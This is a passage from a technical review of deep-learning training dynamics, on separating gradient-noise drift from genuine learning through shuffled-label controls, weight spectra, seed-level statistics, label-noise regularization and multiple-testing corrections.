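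The proof uses symmetry. Each input can be described by its coordinates along the inputs' principal components. Changing the sign of one coordinate in every input gives an equally likely dataset, and since the labels are random, their relation to the inputs doesn't change. Changing the sign of the matching coordinate in the initial weights gives an equally likely initialization. Training then produces the same weights, except that this coordinate has the opposite sign. So if wᵢ and wⱼ are a neuron's weights along two different components, the product wᵢwⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative, and its average is zero. The weights are therefore uncorrelated along the inputs' principal components, so these are also the principal components of the weights.

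This argument also holds for refreshed labels and for pure noise drift, because the inputs shape the gradient noise in the first layer too. Alignment between weights and inputs is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned something.

The transfer experiments are stronger evidence. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images. The second stage went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. They had rescaled the weights to their initial norms before this stage, so larger weights do not explain the speedup. With a different initialization scale and number of random classes, the second stage was slower than training from scratch. They attribute the slowdown to later layers that had specialized in the old labels, leaving many ReLU neurons inactive. Final test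 accuracy on real labels was lower in both setups.

A fixed shuffled-label run can contain noise drift, steady memorization, and structure learned from the inputs. Subtracting it from a real run removes all three, including some genuine learning. The control tests for structure that depends on the real labels and can generalize, not whether the weights move randomly.

Shuffled-label controls suit statistics such as agreement between independently trained networks. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) tracked the outputs of small networks across 20 runs. Runs with true labels produced similar outputs from early in training, while the paths of runs with shuffled labels stayed separate and often ended at isolated points.

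### Outliers with real and shuffled labels

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) applied the control to the spectrum of the weights. Loftus used SGD with momentum to train a fully connected network, with layers of 784, 512, 256, 128 and 10 units, on MNIST handwritten digits with either real or fully random labels. Loftus then compared the 512 × 784 input matrices after both versions had passed 99% training accuracy.

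| Input matrix | Initial | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above the initial noise edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank as a fraction of the maximum | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Mismatch with the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur law | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Level spacing ratio | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The tail index measures how fast the largest tenth of the eigenvalues falls off, and a lower value means a heavier tail. There were 33 eigenvalues above the edge with real labels and 389 with shuffled labels. Loftus concludes that generalization puts structure into a few strong directions while memorization spreads it over many.

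The 389 eigenvalues above the edge don't necessarily reflect new structure, because Loftus computed the edge from the variance of the initial weights. If training simply made every entry noisier, the whole bulk would widen and cross that edge. For a matrix of this shape, the variance would have to grow about 11-fold to put 76% of the eigenvalues above it.

The other rows of the table show that the spectrum changed shape as well as widening. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 11 would have left the effective rank at 0.72 and the tail index at 6.5, but they fell to 0.47 and 3.5. It would also have left the mismatch at 0.006, since the fit adjusts for scale.

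Noise drift that follows the covariance of the images could still widen the spectrum unevenly, carrying many eigenvalues over the old edge while lowering the effective rank. Loftus argues that memorizing many unrelated labels needs a high-rank update, but noise drift usually has high rank too. Correcting the edge for that covariance would help separate memorization from noise drift, as would a noise-only run of the same length. For now, the 76% shows that most of the spectrum left its initial band, but it doesn't establish that the network stored memories in 389 directions.

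The spacing ratio did not change, so it cannot distinguish learning from memorization, or either from no training at all. The ratio compares neighboring gaps between eigenvalues and averages about 0.39 if the eigenvalues are independent and 0.53 if they repel each other as in a random matrix. Loftus explains the constant value partly by saying that SGD changes the matrix only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with 76% of the eigenvalues crossing the edge. A more likely reason is that repulsion between neighbors survives even large changes in the overall spectrum.

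### Prediction across noise levels

Loftus also trained the network at 21 levels of label noise, from fully correct to fully random, with three seeds at each. Loftus then predicted test accuracy at each level from a measure of the weights, using a line fitted to the other 20 levels. R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain, was 0.984 for the tail index of the 256 × 512 matrix, 0.750 for that matrix's effective rank, and only 0.149 for the Frobenius norm of the most informative layer.

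The success did not carry over to other sources of variation. Loftus trained 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay on correct labels, again with three seeds each. The R² for the tail index fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the norm of all the weights. Part of the drop comes from the narrow range of test accuracies, 91.1% to 98.6%.

The high R² is also less surprising because the fraction of wrong labels controls both test accuracy and the amount of memorization in the first experiment. Any statistic that changes smoothly with memorization will therefore predict accuracy well. The tail index is better evidence about the labels than about generalization, and Loftus presents it as a diagnostic of data quality. A version of the index calibrated on artificial noise estimated the share of human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N, a relabeled CIFAR-10, to within 3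 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong and to within 9 points when about 40% were.

### Rank by layer

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that the weights of middle layers had a lower effective rank after training on true labels than on random labels. This held in three kinds of network: a four-layer fully connected network and a VGG, both trained on CIFAR-10, and an LSTM trained to transcribe speech. Yunis averaged the results over three seeds and used a constant learning rate for the two image classifiers, because a falling rate could slow training just as the networks were memorizing the random labels. The LSTM never fitted its random labels completely.

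Yunis also compared neighboring layers, using the absolute cosine between the output directions of one matrix and the input directions of the next. The strongest directions of the middle layers stayed aligned throughout training with true labels, but with random labels the alignment appeared and then vanished. The effect was clearest in the fully connected network. The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so rescaling alone cannot produce the difference.

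In Loftus's input matrix, however, shuffled labels gave the lower effective rank, 0.47 against 0.61. In a convolutional network that Loftus trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank of a large fully connected layer fell from about 0.98 to 0.69 with real labels but only to 0.93 with shuffled ones. Gogulapati's third hidden layer also had a slightly higher rank with shuffled labels. A random matrix of that shape would score about 124, above all three groups. Claims about rank and memorization therefore need to specify the layer.

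### Shuffling also changes the noise

Shuffled labels fall short of an ideal control, which would remove the learnable signal without changing the gradient noise. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) measures how per-example gradients vary around their mean in the last layer of image classifiers. The effective rank of this variation shows how many directions the gradient noise occupies.

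The rank rose as the networks began to memorize corrupted labels and fell after they had fitted them. In a ResNet18 trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the peak depended strongly on the fraction of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank of the gradients | 28.9 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 97.1 |

Bathula and Joshi removed examples one at a time and recalculated the rank to find which ones caused the increase. With half of the labels corrupted, 95% of the 100 most influential examples had wrong labels. Correctly labeled examples that were hard for the network had almost no effect, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The pattern was weaker in a vision transformer, at 69%.

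Noise drift can therefore spread over more directions in a shuffled-label run than in the real run, and the difference varies during training. The drift can also differ in strength. At the end of Gogulapati's runs, the average gradient norm was 3.7 with fixed shuffled labels and 0.36 with correct ones. If most of that is noise, noise drift under plain SGD would be about ten times faster in the control, although AdamW removes much of the difference by rescaling.

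### Matching by steps, loss or path length

Correct-label and shuffled-label runs learn at different speeds, so researchers must decide which checkpoints to compare. Gogulapati's data show how much the choice matters. The table shows which point in the correct-label run matches epoch 100 of the fixed shuffled run.

| Matched quantity | Matching epoch with correct labels | Largest remaining difference |
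|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | Loss of 0.97 with shuffled labels, 0.02 with correct ones |
| Training loss | Within epoch 1 | About a hundred times as many steps with shuffled labels |
| Path length | About 89 | Loss, as when matching by steps |

Matching the real-label and shuffled-label runs by training steps gives both the same number of noisy updates and the same weight decay, so it suits questions about noise drift and the optimizer. But it can compare a network that finished fitting its data long ago with one that is still memorizing, and some statistics, such as the rank of the gradients, peak midway through fitting.

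Matching by loss compares the runs at a similar stage of fitting but after very different training times. Loftus used this method to check the spectral results, and the differences between real and shuffled labels persisted along the whole loss curve. That rules out a difference in fit as the explanation, but not a difference in training time, because the shuffled run needs more steps to reach the same loss and so accumulates more noise drift. Extra drift would push more eigenvalues over a fixed edge, and Loftus did find more outliers in the shuffled run. The loss-matched comparison would have been much stronger evidence if the shuffled run had shown fewer outliers despite its extra steps.

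Path length is the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints. Matching runs by path length lets a researcher compare the structure of their movement when they have moved equally far. The measured length depends on how often the researcher saves checkpoints. With Gogulapati's settings, Adam's typical noise step would add up to a path of about 60 per epoch if measured at every step, while the weights in the correct-label runs moved only about 10 from the start to the end of an epoch. With frequent checkpoints, path length therefore mostly measures jitter that later cancels. Under Adam, this jitter is nearly constant in size, so matching by path length is close to matching by number of steps. Under plain SGD, where steps shrink with the gradient, the two can differ widely.

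No single way of matching the runs holds everything else equal. A difference that appears under all three is harder to attribute to training time, and a noise-only run with as many steps as the shuffled run would test that explanation directly.

### Seeds as the unit of evidence

Gogulapati mainly studied how neurons were arranged, treating each neuron's incoming weights as a point and measuring how strongly the points in the third hidden layer formed loops. After correction for the lengths of the weight vectors, this measure averaged 4.36 over training with correct labels, 2.74 with fixed shuffled labels and 2.58 with refreshed ones. It was higher with correct labels than with either kind of shuffled labels in all five seeds, but neither difference was statistically significant.

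With five seeds, the test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, however large the effect. It assumes that if the labels had no effect, each seed's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. Even when all five differences have the same sign, two patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one (all positive and all negative), so the p-value is 2/32. Gogulapati made seven comparisons, and correcting for them raised the value to 0.4375.

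The study had too few seeds for this test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, so these results do not show that the conditions are alike. Six seeds would have allowed a p-value as low as 0.031 for a single comparison, and nine would have allowed a result to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons.

More measurements from the same runs would not have helped. Gogulapati analyzed 22 checkpoints and five layers of each network, but these share one initialization and one sequence of minibatches, so they tend to deviate together. Only a new seed gives an independent test of the effect. With three seeds, the number Yunis used, this paired test could not give a p-value below 0.25. Loftus's noise experiment also has three seeds at each noise level, but its 21 levels make the overall trend far more secure than any comparison between two of them.

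Researchers can also treat each permutation as the unit of analysis, as in a classical randomization test. They train one network on the real labels and 19 on different permutations, all with the same initialization and minibatch order. If the real run has the highest value of a statistic chosen in advance, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is evidence that the statistic depends on the real labels for that initialization and order, but testing whether it does for others requires more seeds.

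## When gradient noise itself organizes the weights

The baselines described so far try to separate movement due to noise from movement due to learning, which is not always possible. Noise that averages to zero can push weights steadily in one direction, and the solution they reach may generalize better. Conversely, the neurons responsible for a skill can keep changing while the skill stays the same.

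### A valley of equally good solutions

Take a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is their product, and train it to output 1. Every pair with uv = 1 is a perfect solution, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), so the solutions form a curved valley in the loss. Now add fresh noise ε to the target at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the loss is half the squared error r = uv − 1 − ε, SGD makes the updates

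u ← u − ηrv

v ← v − ηru.

Squaring both new weights and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

The terms proportional to r cancel, so the sign of the error doesn't matter. With small steps, any nonzero error shrinks the imbalance between the two weights. In the valley, r is close to −ε, and the imbalance decays as e^(−η²σ²t). With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the weights of a model that starts at (2, 0.5) change as follows.

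| Steps | u | v | Curvature across the valley, u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 2.43 |
| 20,000 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 2.06 |
| 50,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

Without the noise, r would be zero at (2, 0.5) and the weights would never leave it.

The noise moves the weights in the direction (v, u), perpendicular to the valley, which runs in the direction (u, −v). The push along the valley comes from the shape of its walls. Let h be the curvature across the valley and δ the distance of the weights from its floor, so that the loss is about ½hδ². If h changes at rate h′ along the valley, the loss has a slope of ½h′δ² in that direction. This slope pushes the weights toward the wider, flatter part of the valley, whichever side of the floor they are on. The noise keeps the average δ² at about ησ²/2, so each step moves the weights toward the flatter part by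 about η²σ²h′/4 on average.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, give this explanation for networks in general. Fast random motion across the valley produces slow, directed motion along it, and the slow motion takes on the order of 1/η² steps to cover a substantial distance.

The size of the noise leads to the same prediction. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models SGD as approximately minimizing the loss plus η/4 times the expected squared length of the minibatch gradient. On the valley floor the mean gradient is zero, so the added term measures only noise. In the two-weight model this term is proportional to u² + v², which is smallest on the floor at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Arditi and colleagues trained a version of this model with random inputs, and their runs settled at those two points.

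### Noise that improves predictions

The two-weight model computes the same function everywhere on the valley floor. In a larger model, the same push can change predictions on new examples even when the outputs on every training example stay the same. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, tested this by fitting a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 to 2,500 measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise but eventually fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η². Label noise favors solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights, and in this problem those solutions have low rank.

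The movement after training error reached zero fits three of the definitions used here. It is noise drift because label noise drives it. (Blanc and colleagues point out that this noise is equivalent to storing each example twice, once with its label shifted up and once with it shifted down, and sampling at random.) It is also systematic motion because it survives averaging over the noise, and learned structure because it depends on regularities in the data and changes what the model computes.

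Blanc and colleagues proved only that the weights begin to move in this direction, over a distance too small to affect predictions. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to long distances. They showed that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a curvature penalty of strength ησ²/B, where B is the batch size. Li and colleagues allowed other kinds of noise and worked out how much data the effect can save. In one model with d inputs, of which only κ matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to κ ln d for label-noise SGD and to d for gradient descent from a large initialization. Ignoring constant factors, that is 92 examples versus 10,000 when κ = 10 and d = 10,000.

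These results depend on noise that persists after the model has fitted its data. Ordinary minibatch noise vanishes when every example has zero error, and Damian and colleagues note that minibatch SGD then stays at whatever solution it has found, even a poor one. Language models are less likely to get stuck because the same context can have different continuations, so the error never reaches zero.

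Noise can even start feature learning. In the "lazy" regime, a network with large initial weights fits its data while the weights barely move, so it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that label noise can move a network out of this regime. The noise makes the output weights oscillate, which shrinks the larger first-layer weights in the same way that u shrinks above. Once all the weights are small, the signal quickly aligns the first layer with the true function.

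They also trained a WideResNet, a type of image classifier, on 64 images. Its loss followed that of a linearized copy until label noise was added, which made the two losses separate and the norm of the first layer fall. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, randomly changing 5–20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

### Noise that shapes the spectrum

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model exactly and shows that gradient noise biases SGD toward the solutions with the smallest gradient fluctuations. These are flat only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. Otherwise SGD can converge to an arbitrarily sharp solution.

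Arditi and colleagues show what unequal noise does to singular values. They trained a two-layer linear network to copy a 16-dimensional input, with noise of different strengths in the target's 16 coordinates. Each layer's matrix here includes its skip connection, which passes the input through unchanged. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by a and the second multiplies it by 1/a, so that the output is correct. If the label noise in that coordinate has variance λ relative to the average, its contribution to the gradient noise is proportional to

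a² + λ/a².

The minimum is at a = λ^(1/4), so if one coordinate has 16 times the noise variance of another, its singular value is twice as large. The trained networks closely followed this law.

The task is the same in every coordinate, so the pattern comes entirely from the noise. Weight decay pulled the singular values toward 1 without making them equal. Both results are a problem for the random-matrix references described earlier, because noise can produce an orderly spectrum that looks nothing like a random bulk.

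How a network is parameterized also matters. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each learned weight matrix with a product of two matrices, the products shrank toward zero even without weight decay, leaving only the skip connections. The gradient with respect to each factor is proportional to the other factor, so the gradient noise disappears when both are zero. All these experiments used plain SGD at a constant learning rate. The predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the label noise had different principal directions.

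Noise can also select between separate valleys. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a bias toward flatter valleys even when SGD would be stable in all of them. The selection ends when the weights can no longer cross between valleys, which happens later when the noise is stronger.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise proportional to a weight's own size can drive the weight to zero. If a weight grows or shrinks by 10% at each step with equal probability, its average stays the same. But one step up and one step down multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 1,000 steps it is typically at 0.7% of its starting value. Rare, very large values keep the average constant.

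The two-weight model behaves this way near zero. With a positive target y, adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies u + v by about 1 + η(y + ε). The logarithm of this factor averages about ηy − η²σ²/2, so the sum shrinks if

ησ²/2 > y.

The difference u − v always shrinks. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the model therefore never learns a target below 0.005, even though the loss is lower away from zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) derives a condition of the same form for a single neuron with a nonlinear activation.

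In a larger network, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gets no gradient with most activation functions, so SGD leaves those weights at zero. Two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical. Chen and colleagues call these regions of weight space invariant sets, because SGD cannot leave them, and show that noise can pull the weights toward them.

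Several layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. Changes in batch size had no simple effect, which does not fit the theory well because the theory depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

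In another experiment, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues continued training at that rate for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. Longer training at the high rate left fewer distinct neurons and led to higher test accuracy after the drop. They suggest that noise at the high rate holds weak patterns near zero, and that patterns closer to zero take longer to grow after the drop, so the network learns the strong patterns without overfitting the weak ones. They solved this mechanism exactly only for a linear network. In the image classifiers, the evidence is that the reduction in distinct neurons and the improvement in test accuracy occurred together.

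Neurons can also stay nearly identical without any attraction. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) relates how long SGD takes to separate them to the chance of drawing an input that distinguishes them. If one example in a million distinguishes the neurons, SGD with a batch size of 100 draws such an example about once every 10,000 steps.

Some of the earlier baselines would wrongly attribute this kind of movement to something other than noise. A shadow run has zero average displacement, so it cannot reproduce a directed push. Replicate runs all share the push, so it appears in their inner product as systematic movement. Full-batch training on fixed labels would stop the movement, which identifies noise as the cause. Under plain SGD, changing the learning rate also helps identify the cause, because halving it halves the movement per step due to a steady gradient but quarters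 the movement per step due to this effect.

### Representations that change without new learning

*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) narrows the earlier definition of representational drift by requiring that the change not revert to a mean, which excludes temporary jitter. Such drift can mislead anyone who reads a network's internal activity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) simulated a linear network whose weights wandered among solutions that compute the same function. A decoder fitted to the original hidden activity quickly lost accuracy, although the network's outputs had not changed.

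*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) derives the speed of such drift. The network multiplies an n-dimensional input x by a matrix U to get its hidden activity, then multiplies that by a matrix W to get its output. It learns to reproduce x, training on one example at a time with weight decay of strength γ. Rotating the hidden activity and adjusting W to compensate leaves both the output and the decay penalty unchanged, so the best solutions form a continuous family.

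For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the derivation has four steps:

1. Weight decay makes the output slightly too small, by about γx. Each example therefore produces a gradient proportional to γ, even at the best solutions.
2. This noise moves the weights off the family of solutions, and the loss pulls them back. The variance of their displacement settles at about ηγ² in each affected direction.
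3. On the family itself, no example pushes the weights along it. A small displacement ρ creates such a push, with a typical size proportional to ηγρ per step.
4. The push has no preferred direction, so the hidden activity rotates in a random walk. The squared rotation per step is proportional to η²γ² × ηγ² = η³γ⁴.

The full calculation gives a diffusion rate of

η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / [16(1 − γ)].

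The average squared angle grows by twice this amount per step. With η = γ = 0.1 and n = 3, the activity for a given input typically rotates by about 21° in a million steps. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the diffusion 1,000 times slower.

The movement is directed in the two-weight model but random here, because symmetry gives all rotated versions of the network the same curvature and the same amount of noise. Without weight decay, the network would fit every example exactly, so the drift would stop.

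Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also predict that activity for a frequent input drifts more slowly. If one input makes up half of the examples and n is large, its activity drifts at about 46% of the rate for the other inputs. Their simulations closely matched the theory. Sampling noise rotates the activity only within the directions it already occupies, while noise added equally to all the weights would also move the activity into new directions. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) reports that some effects of the data on drift recur across several networks and learning rules and differ from the effects of other noise sources.

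### Changing neurons in OpenCoder

Wilam looked for the same phenomenon in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, using 35 checkpoints from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens. The learning rate was constant throughout. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as `for` loops and the function `len`, Wilam measured how much more strongly each of 147,456 neurons responded to the construct's token when it was used as that construct than when it appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 7,373 neurons with the largest differences (the top 5%) are the construct's carriers.

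To measure the error in this method, Wilam generated the test prompts twice from the same design, with different surrounding code. At a single trained checkpoint, the two versions gave carrier sets that overlapped by 84%. The 16% apparent turnover came only from the choice of prompts, so Wilam subtracted it from every measured change. This correction does not remove minibatch noise. Removing that would require replicate training runs.

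Behavior settled early in training. Sixteen constructs have positions where the grammar determines or strongly limits the next token, and these gave 24 loss curves. After the first 84 billion tokens (4% of training), 20 of the curves were flat, four rose and none fell.

The sets of carrier neurons kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover in excess of measurement error fell from 40% after 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end, which was still about twice the error. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% later rejoined it, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside it. But the sets as a whole did not return to an earlier composition.

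The model also relied more on its current carriers over time. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons did at the first checkpoint, 0.25 more at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 more at the end. In the final model, Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens from the effect of removing random neurons.

To check whether the test could have missed real settling, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured curves and applied the same test. It detected at least 99% of abrupt cases at every point tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual settling equally well up to 500 billion tokens, but missed it completely at 1 trillion and later. It gave no false detections in 338 unaltered curves. This check is especially important because Wilam had to correct the test after seeing the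 data. The original version dated the settling of 12 constructs to the same late checkpoint, but only because it compared the last checkpoints over shorter gaps.

Wilam compared the weights in one of the 24 layers with a free walk under Adam, which covers a distance of η√D. Over 1,000 steps, the three matrices moved 0.51–0.67 of that distance. Over longer gaps, the ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.30 during training, so later steps cancelled each other more. For a gap of 25,000 steps, the distance moved per weight fell from about 0.031 to 0.014. The weights of the carrier neurons moved about as far as those of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, so distance alone would not have revealed which neurons were changing roles.

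Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory explains only part of this. It predicts that the carriers of common constructs change more slowly, but Wilam found no such relationship. It also predicts a steady rate of drift at a constant learning rate, but the turnover slowed. Wilam favors the explanation that training moves among many equivalent sets of neurons within a gradually shrinking region. New learning could also contribute, because the model's loss on its whole training corpus was still falling. Carrier change did slow when the learning rate decayed in a separate branch of training, but the data changed at the same time.

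The study covers one training run of one model and measures the weights of a single layer. The release does not name the optimizer, so the η√D comparison assumes an Adam-family optimizer.

### Two separate questions

Asking whether weight movement is noise or learning combines two questions: whether signal in the data caused the movement, and whether the movement changes what the network computes. The answers are independent, so there are four cases.

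| | Changes what the network computes | Leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal causes the movement** | The two-weight model's first descent to uv = 1; first-layer weights aligning with the true function | Rescaling after a classifier has fitted its training set, which leaves the predicted classes the same |
| **Noise causes the movement** | Recovery of the low-rank matrix under label noise; stochastic collapse that removes distinct neurons | u and v becoming equal; the fourth-root spectrum; rotation of hidden activity |

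OpenCoder belongs in more than one cell. Its carrier changes had little effect on the loss where grammar determines the next token, so for that behavior they belong in the right column. We can't tell which row they belong in without a replicate or full-batch run. Some of the weight movement must also belong in the top-left cell, because the model was still learning from the rest of its corpus.

The answer to the second question can also change over time, because movement that doesn't affect current performance can still affect what the network learns next. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, test accuracy stayed flat while the number of distinct neurons fell, and the benefit appeared only after the learning rate dropped.

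## Testing a claimed transition step by step

Suppose that the updates to a 768 × 768 attention matrix suddenly grow around step 12,000 of a training run, and a researcher claims that the network was learning a new feature. A test of this claim has five steps:

1. Choose the statistic and the window of training steps before looking at the run.
2. Compute the statistic on the updates made within the window.
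3. Compare it with a null run under the same optimizer.
4. Compare it with a matched run that does not make the transition.
5. Check whether the movement changed what the network computes.

### The statistic and its comparisons

The researcher cannot test the claim on the run that suggested it, and so needs runs with new seeds. The transition may come at a different step in each seed, so the researcher should place the window using something other than the weights, such as the first step at which accuracy on the new skill passes 50%. A simple statistic for growth is the squared length of the accumulated update over 1,000 steps, divided by its value over the previous 1,000 steps.

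Measuring distance from initialization would hide most of the jump. In a free random walk, steps 12,000 to 13,000 contribute one-thirteenth of the expected squared distance at step 13,000. Doubling that contribution raises the distance itself by less than 4%.

A layer's spectrum can also look random after the layer has learned something useful. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) trained an image classifier in the lazy regime, where weights barely move. One layer's spectrum still followed the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices almost exactly, yet resetting that layer to its initial weights cut test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. When they subtracted the initial weights and analyzed the difference, the singular vectors with the largest singular values no longer looked random.

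The null run shows how large a jump must be to stand out from noise. If noise spreads evenly over all 589,824 entries of the attention matrix, the growth ratio varies by only about 0.3% between windows, so a 30% rise is far larger than noise would produce. If the noise occupies only 100 directions, the ratio varies by about 20%, and noise alone could plausibly produce a 30% rise. Shadow runs work well for this comparison.

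The matched run should differ from the real one only in whether the feature can be learned from the data. Researchers often turn off weight decay instead, which can remove the signal for learning as well as the shrinkage of the weights. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyzes a two-layer network whose output layer first fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. With weight decay λ, this fit leaves an error roughly proportional to λ, and that error produces the gradient from which the hidden layer then learns useful features. Without decay, the error and the gradient both vanish.

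Tian also trained such networks on modular addition, with 15 seeds. The output layer had a burst of large updates first, and the hidden layer had one later. A researcher who tracked only the total update would have seen a jump while the network was still memorizing, and could have concluded that the new features formed earlier than they did.

### The problem of many looks

A researcher who doesn't fix the window in advance may search every checkpoint and every matrix. With 200 checkpoints and 24 matrices, that is 4,800 tests, which at the 1% level produce an average of 48 false alarms in a run with no transition. Even a jump of 3.5 standard deviations is weak evidence, because about one in 4,800 normally distributed values is that large by chance.

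Noise alone can produce a jump in the weights that coincides with a change in the loss. Suppose each matrix's largest jump is due to noise and is equally likely to occur at any of the 200 checkpoints. The chance that it falls within five checkpoints of a given drop in loss is 11/200, or 5.5%. If the 24 matrices are independent, the chance that at least one has its largest jump that close to the drop is 74%.

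Nearby checkpoints usually give correlated results. Two 20-step windows that start one step apart, for example, share 19 of their 20 updates. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, because averages add whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes the alarms cluster. If results always agree within each block of ten checkpoints, there are 480 independent blocks, and about five of them give false alarms at all ten checkpoints. Ten alarms in a row look much more like a real transition than ten scattered ones. The standard deviation of the number of false alarms also rises from about 7 to about 22.

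The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For an overall level of 5%, each test needs p below about 0.00001, or 4.3 standard deviations if the statistic is normally distributed. This is too strict because there are only 480 independent blocks, for which 3.7 standard deviations would be enough. The correction also depends on the extreme tail of the null distribution, which would take on the order of 100,000 null runs to observe.

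A maximum-statistic correction avoids both problems:

1. Use one set of null runs to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the statistic for each matrix and checkpoint.
2. In a separate set of N null runs, express each value as a number of standard deviations above its mean, and keep only the largest of the 4,800 values from each run.
3. Find the largest value in the real run in the same way.
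4. If k of the N null maxima are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

If none of the maxima from 99 null runs is as large as the real one, p = 0.01. Each null run already contains the correlations between checkpoints and matrices, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate them. Measuring in standard deviations keeps the noisiest matrix from dominating the maximum. If the researcher also tried three statistics and four window lengths, the maximum has to be taken over all 57,600 values.

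How far the correction raises the detection threshold depends on how much the statistic varies under noise. The largest singular value of a random matrix varies very little, and its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) uses this distribution to raise the noise edge slightly, allowing a 10% chance of a false outlier in each matrix. Across 4,800 tests, that would still mean about 480 false alarms. For the earlier 1,000 × 1,000 example, the paper's formula gives an edge of 1.90. Reducing the chance of any false outlier to 5% across all 4,800 tests raises the edge only to about 1.93, well below the learned signal at 2.45. This calculation assumes independent noise entries, but it shows that an outlier can remain significant after correction for many tests much more easily than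 a jump in growth can.

### A spectral gap in 36 runs

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* defines the gap as the difference between the second and third eigenvalues of a 20 × 20 matrix. The matrix is recomputed at each step and contains the dot product of every pair of the last 20 updates to a small transformer's attention weights. Xu trained on the six modular arithmetic operations described earlier, with and without weight decay, using three seeds for each combination.

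| Runs | Steep decline in the gap | Average decline |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking operations, with decay | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same operations, without decay | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| Non-grokking operations, with decay | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| Non-grokking operations, without decay | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

Weight decay alone probably does not explain the steep decline, because five of the six non-grokking runs with decay did not have one. The decline appeared in all 12 grokking runs with decay and in one of the six non-grokking runs, a difference that would have a p-value of 0.0007 if all 18 runs were independent. But in this experiment the operation determines whether a network groks, so seeds of the same operation are not independent evidence about that difference. There are only 15 ways to choose two non-grokking operations out of six, so a test that treats the operation as the unit cannot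 give a p-value below 1/15, or 0.067, and adding operations would help more than adding seeds.

The only decline among the controls came at step 41,700, but the grokking runs all passed 95% test accuracy within 5,000 steps. The control therefore had more than eight times as long to produce a false alarm, and with runs of equal length the decline might have separated the groups perfectly. However, Xu measured the decline from early training to after grokking, and a run that never groks has no such endpoint. A fair comparison needs the same rule for placing the measurement window in every run.

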